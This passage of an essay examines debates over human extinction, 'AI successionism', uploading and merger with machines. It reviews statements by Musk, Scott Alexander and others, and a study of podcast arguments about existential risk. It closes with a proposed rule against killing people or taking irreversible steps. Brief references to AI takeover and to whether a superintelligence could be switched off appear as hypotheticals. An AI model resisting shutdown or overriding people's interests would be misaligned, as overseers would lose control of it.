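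Musk's case is harder to classify. On October 5, 2026, he wrote on X that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Torres reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to mean that we are building a successor species. In 2014, Musk had written that he hoped humans were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence. His new post sounds much more like the view he says Larry Page held.

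If spreading superintelligence is enough for success, humanity does not have to survive, and Musk has abandoned the survival standard. But he wrote "a great success condition", which could mean one achievement among several. A bootloader usually stays in the computer after starting the main system but has nothing more to do, so the metaphor, taken literally, suggests that humans would lose their purpose and leaves open whether they would die. A joking sentence on social media is weak evidence of a considered view, though it matters more coming from someone who runs an AI company.

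Scott Alexander's view is easier to establish because he has written about it at length. In a 2026 open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that superintelligence would want to kill everyone, he compared giving scientists the time and resources to make AI safe with permanently banning AI smarter than humans. He said the ban would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". One reader, Will Solfiac, was shocked that people who work on AI safety would prefer a utopia run by AI to continued human progress without it. Torres interprets Alexander as favouring the extinction of the species.

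The passage shows only that Alexander would not call the humans-only future a success, at least if people reached it by banning smarter AI. It does not address whether biological humans should disappear, and he has condemned AIs that kill people or override their interests. Someone can think survival is necessary but not enough. The "early grave" is even an appeal to survival, since he seems to fear that without advanced AI some other disaster would wipe out humanity. His letter leaves out the option of a ban that people could lift later, which is what the 2025 statement proposes. Such a ban need not keep civilisation in a permanent childhood.

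### The dispute over the word "successionism"

Torres argues that the growing use of the term "AI successionism" misleads the public. Journalists apply it to people who want AIs built from scratch to inherit the world, and a reader who hears only about them could think that everyone else in the industry wants the species to continue. Torres says that many others in Silicon Valley reject this kind of successor but still expect posthumans to take over from *Homo sapiens*. They want the posthumans to be "extensions of us", perhaps uploads or people merged with machines. Torres expects the two groups to argue more and more openly about which kind of extinction is best.

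The table of positions supports part of this claim. *Homo sapiens* disappears in four of its five rows, but "successionism" describes only the last two. Someone who wants every person to upload accepts terminal extinction as fully as Sutton, who welcomes robot successors. Torres also reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that an AI could destroy everything we value, has compared keeping biological humans in a posthuman world to deliberately having a disabled child. If that paraphrase is fair, a person can oppose AI takeover without being committed to preserving the biological species.

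The usual reply is that transformation by choice is not extinction. A girl does not die when she grows into a woman, and if everyone grew into something better in the same way, the end of *Homo sapiens* would harm no one.

This reply fails as a point about words, because even a gentle change could end the species for good. It is much stronger as a point about what would be bad, and Torres would find it especially hard to resist. On Torres's own equivalence view, how bad extinction is depends only on how it comes about, so if everyone freely chose to become posthuman and survived the change, there would be no reason to regret the result.

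Torres's case against people who hope for uploading and merger must therefore rest on the process, which might kill those who go through it or be something most people never have a real choice about. These are serious objections, but they depend on theories of personal identity and predictions about power. Someone who disagrees with Torres on those questions is not therefore in favour of extinction, just as a doctor who prescribes a drug she wrongly believes is safe may be reckless but does not want to poison her patients.

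That distinction matters most for people such as Dario Amodei, who mentioned the risks of uploading as well as its promise. Torres lists him among people who favour extinction without being AI successionists, because Torres predicts that coexistence would collapse. Amodei has not endorsed that prediction.

More precise language would help both sides. A journalist could say whether someone wants *Homo sapiens* to end, would accept its end if people chose it, or is working on something that might end it by accident. "Successionist" would then keep its narrow meaning, and people who hope for universal uploading could no longer oppose successionism to avoid saying which of these positions they hold.

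### Whether agreement on survival lasts

Most arguments about AI and extinction don't address these questions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast and sort their premises into types. They paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and in 82% of the 9,182 pairs the two conclusions contradicted each other. The speakers differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, both treated human extinction as unacceptable.

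The same study gives a reason for caution about this apparent agreement on values. Speakers left about 40% of their definitions and 42% of their value judgements unstated, but only 9% of their factual claims. Two guests can easily agree that extinction is unacceptable if neither says what would count as extinction. The language models had to infer the missing premises, and they were unlikely to find a disagreement about uploads when both speakers were thinking of a machine that kills everyone.

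Koçak and colleagues found that values and definitions played a much larger part when guests discussed AI companions, because people disagreed about whether a bond with an artificial partner was a genuine human connection. The dispute over successors is more like this one. Two people could agree about everything an upload can do and feel, and still disagree about whether humanity survives in it.

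Researchers have sometimes chosen the word "survival" because it seems to avoid such arguments. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls human survival a "simpler-to-agree-upon concept". But it sets aside several debates, including whether humanity would be extinct if human emulations kept running after the last biological human died. Setting that question aside is reasonable for engineers trying to stop an AI from killing everyone in the next decade, because there would be no emulations by then, but it is less reasonable for anyone planning for the next thousand years.

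More people can accept the sentence "humanity must survive" if its meaning is left vague, but they still disagree about what must survive. If it means that *Homo sapiens* must continue, Finneron-Burns and supporters of coexistence can accept it, but Bostrom, Shiller and people who want everyone to upload cannot. If it means that valuable minds descended from us must continue, Bostrom can accept it but Finneron-Burns cannot.

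### A narrower wording that most could share

People who want different futures might still agree on how to approach them. They could adopt a narrower rule that nobody may kill or sterilise people against their will to make way for successors, and that nobody may yet take a step that humanity as a whole could not undo.

Supporters of coexistence could easily accept this. So could those who would hand the world to an AI with human values, since they would lose only time. A person who wants to upload could accept it too, because humanity can carry on without her even though her own scan cannot be undone. Shiller already rules out force. Even someone who cares only that worthwhile minds exist usually has reason to wait until researchers know whether a proposed successor is conscious and what it values.

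The rule would bind opponents of posthumans as well. It would forbid a ban that later generations could never repeal, since that would be an irreversible step, so Bostrom could accept the rule without agreeing to a crunch. People who want *Homo sapiens* to last forever would probably prefer the word "ever" to "yet" in the rule, but they could accept it as a minimum.

The wording has to prohibit killing rather than "involuntary deaths", because transhumanists regard death from old age as involuntary too. About 60 million people die each year, so some 600 million would die during a ten-year delay like the one in Plan A. If advanced AI could have prevented many of those deaths, a rule against involuntary deaths might be a reason to hurry. A rule against killing avoids this problem, but people whom AI could have saved might still die during the delay. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing soon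 and thinks the danger is small could reasonably refuse to sign.

Merging with machines is the hardest case to fit under the rule. If people add a little machine intelligence each year and fall behind if they refuse, there may be no single step that anyone could forbid. Humanity might lose the ability to go back years before this became clear. A government could ask whether people can still live well without the latest upgrade, but that question has no precise answer either.

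LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about a more urgent question, whether people could recover from their mistakes with superintelligence. The rule would allow building it if people could switch it off afterward, because building it would then be reversible. Otherwise the rule would forbid building it for now, much as the 2025 statement does. This disagreement does not depend on what "humanity" means, and engineers can at least gather evidence about it before anyone has to decide whether an upload is human.
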